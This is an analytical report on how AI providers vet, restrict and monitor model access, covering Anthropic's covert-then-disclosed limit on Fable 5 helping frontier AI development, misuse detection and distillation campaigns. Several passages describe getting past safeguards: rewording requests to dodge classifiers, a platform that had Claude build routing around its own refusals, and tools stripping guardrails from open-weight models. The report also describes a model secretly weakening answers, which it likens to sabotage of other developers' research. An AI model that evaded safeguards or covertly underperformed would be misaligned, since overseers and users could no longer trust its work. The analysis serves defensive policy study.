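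David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, considered a leak almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. (He also concluded that China must already have it, for which he gave no evidence.) The arithmetic supports his main point. Suppose each approved person has a 0.1% chance in a year of letting an outsider in, whether through carelessness or on purpose. If 3,000 people have access and their chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak is:

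1 − (1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 0.95

For a single team of 25, the limit in Specialized Access, the probability would be about 2.5%. But the limit applies to each organisation, so 200 full teams would have 5,000 users, which raises the probability above 99%. Seat limits help an organisation keep track of its own users, but they keep the whole tier small only if the provider also limits the number of organisations.

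Leaked access does less damage than leaked weights because the provider can revoke it. But the provider has to notice the leak first, and this group reportedly used the model for two weeks before the story appeared.

Approved members could also share access deliberately. On Anthropic's Team plans, approval covers every user in the organisation, including colleagues who do no security work. A reseller could register a real company, pass the checks and then forward requests from customers Anthropic has never checked. Anthropic's terms forbid this, but Anthropic could not detect it from the application documents. It would have to notice that one small firm's requests look like the work of dozens of unrelated people.

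It is even harder to screen out a qualified applicant with bad aims. Certificates and published research are evidence of skill, not intent, and skilled people may gain the most from a better model. Anthropic's ban on requests with "stated malicious intent" catches only people who state their intent.

Demanding stronger evidence would keep out more of these people, but it would also keep out more people with honest purposes. A new testing firm may have to wait a year for access. An individual who writes exploits for lawful research can't apply for Red Team Access at all. Some of these firms and researchers will turn to open-weight models, where nobody monitors their work.

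### A tier for building AI systems

None of these programmes is designed to vet people who want to build AI systems. A tier for them would be harder to design, mainly because they have fewer ways to prove their purpose.

A penetration tester can show that a system's owner agreed to the test, but someone who wants help writing scaffolding or fine-tuning a model has no such consent to show, because building an AI system is lawful, usually harmless and needs nobody's agreement. There is also no register of accredited agent builders, and many competent ones are self-taught. A reviewer would have to rely on who employs the applicant, which would favour large companies and reveal little about what the system is for.

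A builder may not yet have a harmful purpose when the provider helps, since a few lines of instructions can later turn a harmless agent into a ChaosGPT. The builder could truthfully apply for access to build a customer-service agent, receive all the code, and rewrite the agent's goals a month later on a computer the provider can't see. Unlike a request for a working exploit, a request for code that lets an agent retry after an error contains no clue to the danger.

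The number of applicants would be a problem too. Suppose a million people apply, of whom 100 intend harm, and the reviewers correctly reject 90% of the harmful applicants but wrongly reject 2% of the honest ones:

999,900 × 0.02 ≈ 20,000

Sorting users into access tiers would turn away about 20,000 honest builders to stop 90 harmful ones, and the 90 could still use an open-weight model. A provider could justify that only for capabilities that few honest builders need and that substitutes lack. Ordinary scaffolding meets neither condition, because many honest builders need it and substitutes also provide it.

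Giving users only the finished output, which works well for software repairs, also fails here because the output is an AI system that could itself do harm.

A tier for building AI systems would therefore work better if it verified facts about the system rather than the builder's motives. An applicant could name the person who will operate the system and can switch it off, list the accounts and machines it will control, and show that their owners agree. This would be similar to the permission a penetration tester gets from a system's owner. It would suit an agent that works inside one company's databases, because the company can confirm the arrangement. It would work much less well for an agent like MJ Rathbun, which operated on websites whose owners had agreed only to the usual terms.

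The provider could also insist on running the finished system itself. Shevlane proposed this for fine-tuning, with the developer checking each change and keeping the altered model on its own servers. The provider could then see whether a customer-service agent had started looking for passwords, and shut it down. Many companies would object because they would have to show their products to a supplier that may compete with them, and couldn't switch suppliers without rebuilding. The arrangement also wouldn't cover a builder who takes the code and connects it to downloaded weights.

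## Restricting help with AI development itself

A provider can refuse certain kinds of help to everyone instead of sorting users. In June 2026, Anthropic limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help people develop frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). This is the best-documented attempt to stop people from using one model to build others, and it caused a fierce dispute.

### A limit that users couldn't see

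Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Its launch post described the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, but did not mention a fourth limit, on AI development. Anthropic had described that limit in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open-weight models, drew attention to the limit in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

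*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording of the limit, which covered requests such as building pretraining pipelines, designing AI chips, and writing software for distributed training, which spreads one training run over many chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and Anthropic would not tell the user. Anthropic listed three ways to weaken the answers: altering the request before it reached the model, adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction, or fine-tuning a small part of the model.

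Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still be large. If they accounted for all the affected traffic and used the model as much as the average customer, the share of their requests with weakened answers would be at least:

0.03% ÷ 0.1% = 30%

If they used it ten times as much as the average customer, the share would be at least 3%.

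Protests began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, calling the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic backed down late the next day. It told WIRED that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, revised on 11 June, describes the visible version. In the company's apps, Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests and the user gets a notice, as with the other classifiers. A program that calls Fable 5 directly gets a refusal with a stated reason, unless its programmer has set up a fallback. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

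### Why Anthropic hid the limit

The blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the limit, which was that people probe safeguards for gaps. If users can see the fallback, they know the classifier has recognised their request and can reword it until the notice stops appearing. To withstand this, a visible classifier has to flag a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. A hidden limit could be narrower, and Anthropic could release the model sooner. When Anthropic made the limit visible, it warned users to expect more false alarms.

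That is a good reason to expect a hidden limit to be harder to evade, but hiding it also harms other users. A researcher whose training code runs slowly could not tell whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened the answer. Users also could not report false alarms, because they would not see them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that openly downgrading 0.3% of requests would do less harm than secretly weakening 0.03%, if the secrecy made many more people distrust the model.

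The same post observes that every AI company restrains its models in ways users can't see, for example to keep them from writing sexual or violent material. But someone who asks for a violent story can see that the result is tame, whereas mediocre training code can pass for the model's best effort.

The hidden limit also resembled a risk that Anthropic studies and the system card lists, which is that models could undermine research at other AI developers. In that scenario the model acts against Anthropic's wishes, whereas here it would have been following them, but the affected researcher could not tell which was happening.

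### The ban in the terms of service

Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the company's claim that such bans are standard across the industry. The consumer terms prohibit using Claude to develop competing products, "including to develop or train" any AI models. Read literally, this could cover a student training a model for homework.

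A ban of this kind is easy to write, but it works only if the provider notices a breach and the customer has something to lose. A company with a reputation to protect and a legal department may comply. Anthropic later said that its main concern was foreign adversaries, who can open another account when they lose one. It wrote in the system card that enforcing the ban with classifiers would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

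It is unclear whether other developers also use classifiers to enforce their bans. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* said in June that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. But that comparison covers all the filters, and the article's example, a downgrade after the question "What is protein?", is unrelated to AI development.

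### The limit in later models

Anthropic has kept the limit on its Fable models but has not applied it to every model since. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describe the current rules. Both mention kernels, which are small programs that carry out one kind of calculation quickly on a particular chip.

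| Model | Examples of work the limit covers | What happens to a flagged request in Anthropic's apps |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training, AI chip design | Fable 5 gives a weakened answer without telling the user |
| Fable 5 after the reversal | The same | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice |
| Opus 5 | None | |
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, current rules | Distributed training, AI chip design, kernels for certain non-standard chips | An Opus model answers, with a notice |
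| Opus 5.5 | A small set of tasks, such as kernels for certain AI chips | Opus 5 answers, with a notice |

The mention of non-standard chips fits a reason Anthropic gave during the dispute. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that gets the most out of them, and that the limit keeps people from using Claude to improve adversaries' chips.

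Anthropic also charges for refused requests in this category, even when the model has produced nothing, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. This is a weak replacement for secrecy, because a state-backed laboratory could easily afford the charges. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens, so a thousand refused requests of 10,000 tokens each would cost $100.

The case for the limit holds only if the model speeds up AI development considerably, other developers may build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards, a classifier can pick out the requests that matter, and people who are refused have no good substitute.

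### How much the model speeds up AI development

Anthropic's own assessments only partly support the claim of a large speed-up. Its research staff had estimated large gains in output from an earlier model, Mythos Preview. But in the system card for Fable 5, the company reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. It also found that the model did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

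Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) similarly reports that the model remained well below the company's human researchers and that its effect on the pace of research was in line with earlier trends.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes a tension between these assessments and the limit, since Anthropic treats the model as too weak to count as dramatically accelerating AI research but strong enough to withhold from rivals. The two positions are compatible, because a model can be a great help without doubling the pace of progress. Suppose that coding takes up 40% of a rival's twelve-month project, and that Fable 5 makes the coding twice as fast:

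12 × (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 2) = 9.6 months

The project would move 25% faster overall. That is well short of a doubling, but it could decide a close race.

### Whether other developers would be less careful

In the system card, Anthropic says it is concerned about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it remains uncertain how severe this risk is. The concern is reasonable, because OpenAI lost control of agents that broke into Hugging Face despite its expert staff, and many developers have less experience and smaller security teams.

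But the classifier assesses only the request, so a careful laboratory and a reckless one that ask for the same training software get the same refusal. Anthropic's help pages direct security professionals and life scientists to verification programmes, but list no such programme for AI developers. If missing safeguards are the problem, a developer should be able to earn an exemption by showing that it has them. Few companies would want to show their training methods to a competitor, so an independent body would probably have to check the safeguards.

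Anthropic also still uses its best models for its own research. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, argued that it had chosen "the opposite of the safe path", because the leading laboratory would keep advancing the frontier and widen its lead over everyone else. He proposed instead barring the leader from using its top model for frontier work and letting everyone else do so. Howard thought that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but a rival with access could overtake the leader and push the frontier further. His objection to Anthropic's arrangement is stronger, because slowing only one's competitors reduces the overall pace of AI development by less than slowing everyone, and it concentrates power in the company that decides who must slow down.

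In the September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The limit makes the world safer only if the company it favours is more careful than those it holds back, and no outside body has established that.

### Whether a classifier can pick out the right requests

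Frontier development uses many of the same methods as ordinary AI research and safety research. Someone studying how harmful aims arise in training may have to train models, sometimes large ones. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, complained that the limit would also hold back AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Most such projects probably fall outside the stated target. But the software that spreads a training run over thousands of chips may look much the same whether the model will design drugs or compete with Claude, so a classifier has little basis to distinguish them.

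Anthropic replied that the limit does not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work. As of September 2026, its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger a refusal. It describes the volume of these false alarms as low but gives no figure.

Even a low volume can mean that most refusals are mistakes, because real frontier development is rare. In a hypothetical million requests, suppose that 100 come from people developing rival frontier models. The classifier catches 90 of these and wrongly flags just 0.02% of the rest:

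999,900 × 0.0002 ≈ 200

It would flag about 290 requests, or 0.03% of traffic, and roughly two-thirds of them would be harmless. Anthropic's estimate of affected traffic is therefore weak evidence of how accurate its classifier is.

The classifier also checks everything the model reads, including uploaded files and search results. A student who asks for a summary of an article on distributed training could trigger it without writing any training code. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes users who said they had started choosing their words to avoid the filters. It says most of them were presumably joking, but notes that people with bad intentions can use the same tactic.

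### What a refused developer can use instead

A refusal slows a rival only by as much as the substitute is worse. In the example of the twelve-month project, suppose that the fallback model makes coding 1.6 times as fast instead of twice as fast:

12 × (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 1.6) = 10.2 months

The limit would then delay the project by 0.6 months, or about 18 days.

Opus 5 weakens the argument that Fable 5 has no good substitute. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes it as coming close to Fable 5's "frontier intelligence" at half the price, and Anthropic placed no limit on its help with frontier AI development. A developer who can't get this help from Fable 5 could therefore switch to a nearly equal model from the same company. But the gap between the two models may be wider on distributed training than on average. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the best model was far ahead of the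 others at building AI systems.

Anthropic's largest competitors, OpenAI and Google, need its models least because they have frontier models of their own. The limit is a bigger obstacle for start-ups, universities and open-weight developers, which have less influence on how fast frontier AI advances. It may also hold back foreign laboratories, which Anthropic named as the main target, but they can also use open-weight models.

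### Anthropic's commercial interest

A company benefits from forbidding customers to build competing products, whether or not the ban makes anyone safer. Anthropic justifies the limit in the system card by citing the risks of faster AI development. It describes the same category in its developer guide as help with "competing AI models", which its commercial terms restrict. Lambert called the original policy a market entrenchment tactic, and Ball thought the policy would strengthen the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolies.

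The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reports that developers also feared Anthropic would restrict basic features of AI-powered apps to protect its own products. Martin Casado, a venture capitalist, had predicted in April that eventually only the companies that make the strongest models would be able to use them. He sits on the board of Cursor, which competes with Anthropic's coding product, so he has a commercial interest. Anthropic had already strained relations with customers by launching a design tool that competed with Figma, one of its partners.

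*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues in Anthropic's defense that any business may reasonably keep its best product from helping competitors. This supports the limit as a commercial decision but not as a safety measure, and Anthropic presented it as both. Anthropic also released Opus 5 without the limit, which is some evidence against both explanations. A company determined to hold back rivals, or convinced that helping them was dangerous, would probably have restricted a model that strong.

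Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* reports that in late July, after the secrecy had ended, some researchers still objected to a powerful model that wouldn't answer AI research questions. An Anthropic spokeswoman said the company's measures were necessary to keep its models safe and to prevent adversaries from using them to create severe risks. The article also describes founders and researchers who had begun switching to cheaper models, mainly because Anthropic's products competed with their own or those of other companies. If the limit drives away more customers, Anthropic will no longer be able to see what they build.

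### Three requests

The limit targets the pace of frontier development, not harmful objectives. The cheap ways to build a harmful system start from an existing model and mostly involve no work that the limit covers. Three invented requests to Fable 5.1 illustrate this mismatch. The outcomes are predictions based on Anthropic's descriptions of the limit, not test results.

A student asks for a program to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter model on course notes, using one rented chip. The frontier-development classifier should correctly allow this request, since the job needs no distributed training or special kernels. But someone fine-tuning the same model to write fraudulent emails could ask for the same program and supply the examples later, and so could a careless company whose data is full of insecure code. Neither request would trigger the classifier, because it detects signs of frontier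 work rather than bad training data.

An engineer at a rival laboratory asks for help with software that keeps a training run on 10,000 chips going when some of them fail. The limit was designed for this kind of work, so the classifier should flag the request and an Opus model should answer it. Whether that is right depends on facts about the laboratory that the classifier doesn't have. If the laboratory is about to train a powerful model with poor safeguards, a delay could be valuable, because a system that learned a harmful aim there could do far more damage than a criminal's agent. But the refusal could make things worse if the laboratory is more careful than Anthropic. Either way, the laboratory has skilled engineers and other models, so it would probably lose days or weeks rather than abandon the run.

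A criminal asks for code that connects a model to a web browser and a database, saves its progress and tries again after an error. The criminal plans to add instructions for stealing passwords later. The frontier-development classifier should allow this request, because agent scaffolding is unrelated to training a frontier model. Of the three, this person is the most likely to build a system with a harmful objective, and gets the full help of Anthropic's best public model. Asking for an exploit or malware as well might trigger the cybersecurity classifier, but asking for the scaffolding alone would not.

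Anthropic could widen the limit to cover scaffolding, but that would also block the many companies that build agents for legitimate purposes. Anthropic would need evidence from more than one request to tell the criminal's project from theirs.

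## Detecting harmful building by monitoring use

A provider that cannot judge a project from one request can watch what the customer does over days or weeks. Software checks each request as it arrives, other software compares an account's requests over time, and people investigate the accounts that look suspicious. The provider then bans the accounts of customers it considers guilty and may warn other companies.

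In a hypothetical project, a builder spends six weeks using a coding model to make an agent that logs in to strangers' accounts at online shops and spends the gift credit stored there. The early requests are for scaffolding, browser control and a database. Later ones are about failed logins and running hundreds of copies at once. The builder writes the harmful instructions without the model's help, so a company making a legitimate shopping assistant could send nearly all the same requests.

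### Single requests

Classifiers check one request at a time, sometimes along with the conversation so far, so they would flag the builder in the example only if the builder asked for something plainly criminal.

Google Threat Intelligence Group found a real example, malware it calls HONESTCUE that requests computer code from a Gemini model while it runs. Google thinks the request would probably not look malicious to anyone who didn't know where it came from.

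Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 users chatted with over 4,700 invented people, and the apps charged for extra messages. Claude's instructions read like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single exchange revealed that the studio was deceiving its customers for money.

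### An account over time

Software that examines a whole account can connect requests made weeks apart. For example, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts that Russian-speaking criminals were probably using to develop malware, including tools for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. The model had refused openly malicious requests, so the users asked for components that also have lawful uses. They used only a few accounts and kept returning to the same code in different conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of a continuing project rather than occasional experiments.

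In the invented project, monitoring at this layer would show the scaffolding, the database and the failed logins together. That combination might justify a closer look, but the legitimate shopping assistant has the same parts. The best clue would be test data containing the passwords of many unrelated people, which a careful builder might never send.

Counting suspicious requests isn't a reliable way to find the most dangerous accounts either. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse over one year. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, and the median account had used it for 16 different attack techniques. The account with the highest risk score, which belonged to a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign, had used it for 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk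 accounts had each used it for about as many. The campaign was more dangerous because its operators had built scaffolding that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another.

Anthropic is developing ways to recognise such chains of unsupervised actions. They will help only when the finished agent itself runs on Claude.

### Investigations and bans

A human investigator can read the project from the beginning and look for evidence elsewhere. Anthropic also has tools that summarise large numbers of conversations, so its staff can find patterns without reading everything. Some leads come from outside the company, including from partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. OpenAI linked the malware developers to criminal groups partly through their posts in a Telegram channel, but it could not check what the developers did with the code outside ChatGPT.

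Investigating a blocked request can uncover the platform behind it. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could help it spread and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform's developers had been using Claude to help with their work.

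Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developers then got Claude to write much of the code for a feature that sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. Claude was helping to build a way around its own safeguards, but the work looked like routine maintenance because the developers described it as a fix for excessive refusals, which honest programmers also complain about.

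A ban also ends the provider's view of the project, so there can be a reason to watch for a little longer before acting.

### False alarms

Because harmful builders are so rare, monitoring produces mostly false alarms, as vetting and the frontier-development classifier do. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 100 belong to people building something harmful. Over a year, its software flags 90% of the harmful accounts and 0.1% of the innocent ones:

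100 × 0.90 = 90 true alarms

9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. If the provider banned every flagged customer, it would wrongly ban about 110 customers for each harmful builder it stopped.

Now suppose a second review keeps 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones:

90 × 0.90 = 81 true alarms

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false alarms

More than half of the remaining accounts are still innocent, and 19 of the 100 harmful builders have escaped.

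The second review also takes a lot of staff time. If a reviewer needs four hours to understand a project that ran for several weeks, about 10,000 alarms would take 40,000 hours, or a year's work for 25 people. A large provider could afford to employ them. But if the software checked every account monthly and flagged a different 0.1% of innocent people each time, the provider would need about 300 reviewers.

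The assumption that reviewers dismiss 99% of false alarms may be too generous, because many of the innocent people flagged would be penetration testers or programmers automating websites, whose work resembles an attack. If reviewers dismissed only 90% of these alarms, 1,000 innocent people would remain on the list with the 81 harmful builders. An AI model could do the review more cheaply, but it would add little if it made the same mistakes as the original detector.

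Real ban numbers are much larger than in this example. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The overturned bans were about 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of all bans. Neither figure is the error rate, because some wrongly banned people never appeal and the owners of fake accounts have little reason to.

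These bans also cover much more than harmful building. For example, Anthropic may ban people for opening an account from an unsupported location. The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million bans for the previous six months. The nearly eightfold increase is weak evidence of a rise in harmful building, because a single operation can open thousands of fake accounts.

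A mistaken ban can stop all work at a business that runs on the model until the provider answers an appeal. A provider can limit this damage by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. For example, it can ask someone building a shopping agent whose accounts the agent will use. Answering takes an honest person a few minutes. The question may not stop a liar, but the answer gives the provider a statement to compare with later requests.

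### Distillation campaigns

The largest operations that providers report catching are attempts to copy their models through distillation. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The range of questions suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time.

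Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running much larger campaigns. They allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The pattern was visible only when Anthropic compared accounts. Some shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. In other cases, hundreds of accounts together sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times.

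By September, Anthropic had reported campaigns by seven Chinese developers since its February report. The table combines figures from both reports. The figures cover periods of different lengths, so the totals can't be used to rank the developers.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
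| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude not only for copying but also to help develop training environments, internal infrastructure and new model designs. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, but when stronger safeguards spoiled the results, it likewise switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

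These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and Fortune (2026) presents the February claims that way. Anthropic reports that other companies saw some of the same actors, but most of the evidence is in logs that outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic's counts of exchanges are probably more reliable than its identification of who was behind them, because it can count its own traffic directly.

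Distillation matters to access control because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic's experiments suggest that a copied model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the training exchanges contain little about those subjects. But success in detecting distillation is a poor guide to success in detecting harmful agents. Distillation requires enormous numbers of answers, which leave a statistical pattern. The builder of the shopping agent might need only a few hundred, all from one account, and a detector designed for mass copying would not distinguish that builder from any other customer.

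### The share that providers miss

None of these reports can show what share of harmful builders a provider catches, because the provider doesn't know how many there were in total. A provider that banned 90 builders may have caught 90 out of 100 or 90 out of 9,000.

The published cases aren't a random sample of those a provider found. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, and Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify. In Guru and colleagues' sample, the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

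A provider could estimate the missing number by comparing two detection methods that work independently. Suppose one finds 60 harmful accounts, another finds 40, and 24 accounts are on both lists. The method that found 40 accounts caught 24 of the other method's 60, or 40%. If it also caught 40% of all harmful accounts, the total is:

60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100

Together, the two methods found 76 accounts, so they missed about 24. The true number of missed accounts would probably be higher, because a builder who hides well from one method is likely to hide well from the other.

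Staff could also build harmless imitations of harmful projects through ordinary accounts and record how many the monitors flag. This would test detection only of projects the staff thought of, and criminals may invent others. Outsiders can test safeguards too. In *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office found that its investigators could circumvent the safeguards of four leading AI platforms.

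### Keeping records for 30 days

A provider cannot compare requests over weeks unless they are stored. Many businesses have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their requests or the model's answers after processing them. According to OpenAI's developer guide, such a contract keeps customers' content out of the company's abuse-monitoring logs. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but an investigator can't later reconstruct the project the requests belonged to.

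On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models' answers, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

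The chikungunya case supports the rule. The platform reached Claude through a service with zero retention, which hid the researchers' questions. Anthropic seems to have discovered the work only because some of it went through other accounts. Records can also protect the customer. In another case, criminals stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone comparing the requests from those weeks with the company's usual work would have had a good chance of noticing.

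However, requests from a bank or law firm contain other people's secrets, and the law may restrict who can see them. A software company sends its source code to a provider that may compete with it. A thief could also steal any stored copy, or a court could demand it. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that customers objected.

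The rule also keeps records for only 30 days, and many software projects take longer. By the end of the six-week shopping project, Anthropic would have deleted the records from the first 12 days unless something had been flagged. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule applies only to the Fable and Mythos models, and eligible businesses can still use the others with zero retention. Yet apart from one distillation case, all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved those other models. The rule is therefore more a precaution against what stronger models might make possible than a response to misuse of the stronger models so far.

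Both companies have since looked for a compromise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets businesses keep the records in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software searches those records for signs of misuse and sends any warnings to the business's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention.

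This arrangement suits a bank worried about a stolen key or a dishonest employee. It would be much less useful against a company that criminals set up as a front, because the warning would go to the criminals.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected problem. It can then act against a guilty customer, but its staff can't read the content, so they can't do the second review that removed most of the false alarms in the calculation above. An innocent customer would have to volunteer the evidence that the alarm was false.

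Letting the customer hold the records seems a reasonable compromise for a large bank, whose identity is certain and whose own security staff want to catch wrongdoers. The case for the provider keeping them is much stronger when the customer is a small, unknown company, even though its secrets matter just as much to it.

### Projects split between companies

Longer records don't help a provider that receives only part of a project. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, by the security company ThreatDown, examines Kriminal, a chatbot that its sellers market to criminals for $12.99 to $99 a month. Its website's code lists xAI's Grok as the main model, with models from Mistral and Meta for specialised jobs and Anthropic's Claude for long documents, although the sellers claim that Kriminal isn't a wrapper around somebody else's model. The chatbot also identified itself as Grok when the researchers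 asked. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* notes that the link to Claude is less well confirmed.

Other legitimate companies provide Kriminal's hosting, web search and payments, and each sees only its own part of the operation. The payment company can see that somebody paid but not what they bought, and a model provider receives only some of the questions. ThreatDown concludes that shutting Kriminal down would take about a dozen separate complaints.

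The dating-app studio also divided its work among three models. Claude held the conversations, another suggested replies for the paid staff, and the third made the profile pictures.

Providers can respond by sharing what they find. OpenAI passed on technical details of the malware operation to industry partners, and Anthropic told the other AI companies about the dating apps. The details are useful only if they let another company recognise the same builder under a different name. Network addresses and payment details can do that only roughly, because different users can share the same accounts or network. Anthropic found that accounts carrying Alibaba's traffic had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and that one network of more than 20,000 fake accounts mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. Sharing also has to be fast, since the operator of the biology platform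 returned within days.

Companies that compared alarms could also make fewer mistakes. Suppose two companies serve the same 10 million people, the 100 harmful builders use both, and each company's detector has the error rates given earlier. If their mistakes are unrelated, the people flagged by both would include:

100 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 81 harmful builders

9,999,900 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10 innocent people

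This catches as many harmful builders as the second review did, with a tenth of the false accusations. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because both detectors would tend to flag the same penetration testers. The companies would also have to compare lists that each contain about 10,000 innocent customers. An independent body could match the lists using coded identifiers and reveal only the names that appear on both.

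Such a scheme would need a legal basis, since privacy law may restrict sharing customers' details and an agreement among competitors to refuse certain customers could look like collusion. It would also need a rule about what providers may do after a match. If every company copied one provider's bans automatically, the 100 innocent people left after the second review would lose access to all the leading models at once. A provider that receives a warning from another company should therefore check its own records before it bans anyone, and the person should be able to challenge the original accusation.

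## Judging how long a restriction lasts once weights spread

Access tiers and monitoring work only while customers' requests pass through the provider's computers. Somebody who has a model's weights can run it on their own machine, where the provider can't close their account or investigate their logs. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that publishing a model's weights permanently removes the developer's ability to ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. Theft has the same effect, though at first only the thief can use the model without these controls.

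A restriction on a closed model is therefore useful only while open-weight models are less capable, even if nobody breaks it. If another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the people the restriction turned away can download that one, and the difference between success rates in the formula for harms prevented falls to zero.

### Altered open-weight models

In May 2026 the Financial Times published an investigation of software that removes safeguards from open-weight models. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times reprint, reports that the Financial Times used a free tool to alter Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details. The Financial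 Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested whether such models would answer, which is a much weaker test than whether the answers would help anyone carry out an attack.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool, told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 models with it and had downloaded them 13 million times. These figures are his own, and they average about 3,700 downloads per model, although a few popular models probably account for most of the total. The download count is also not a count of users, since one person may try many versions and automated programs may download the same model repeatedly.

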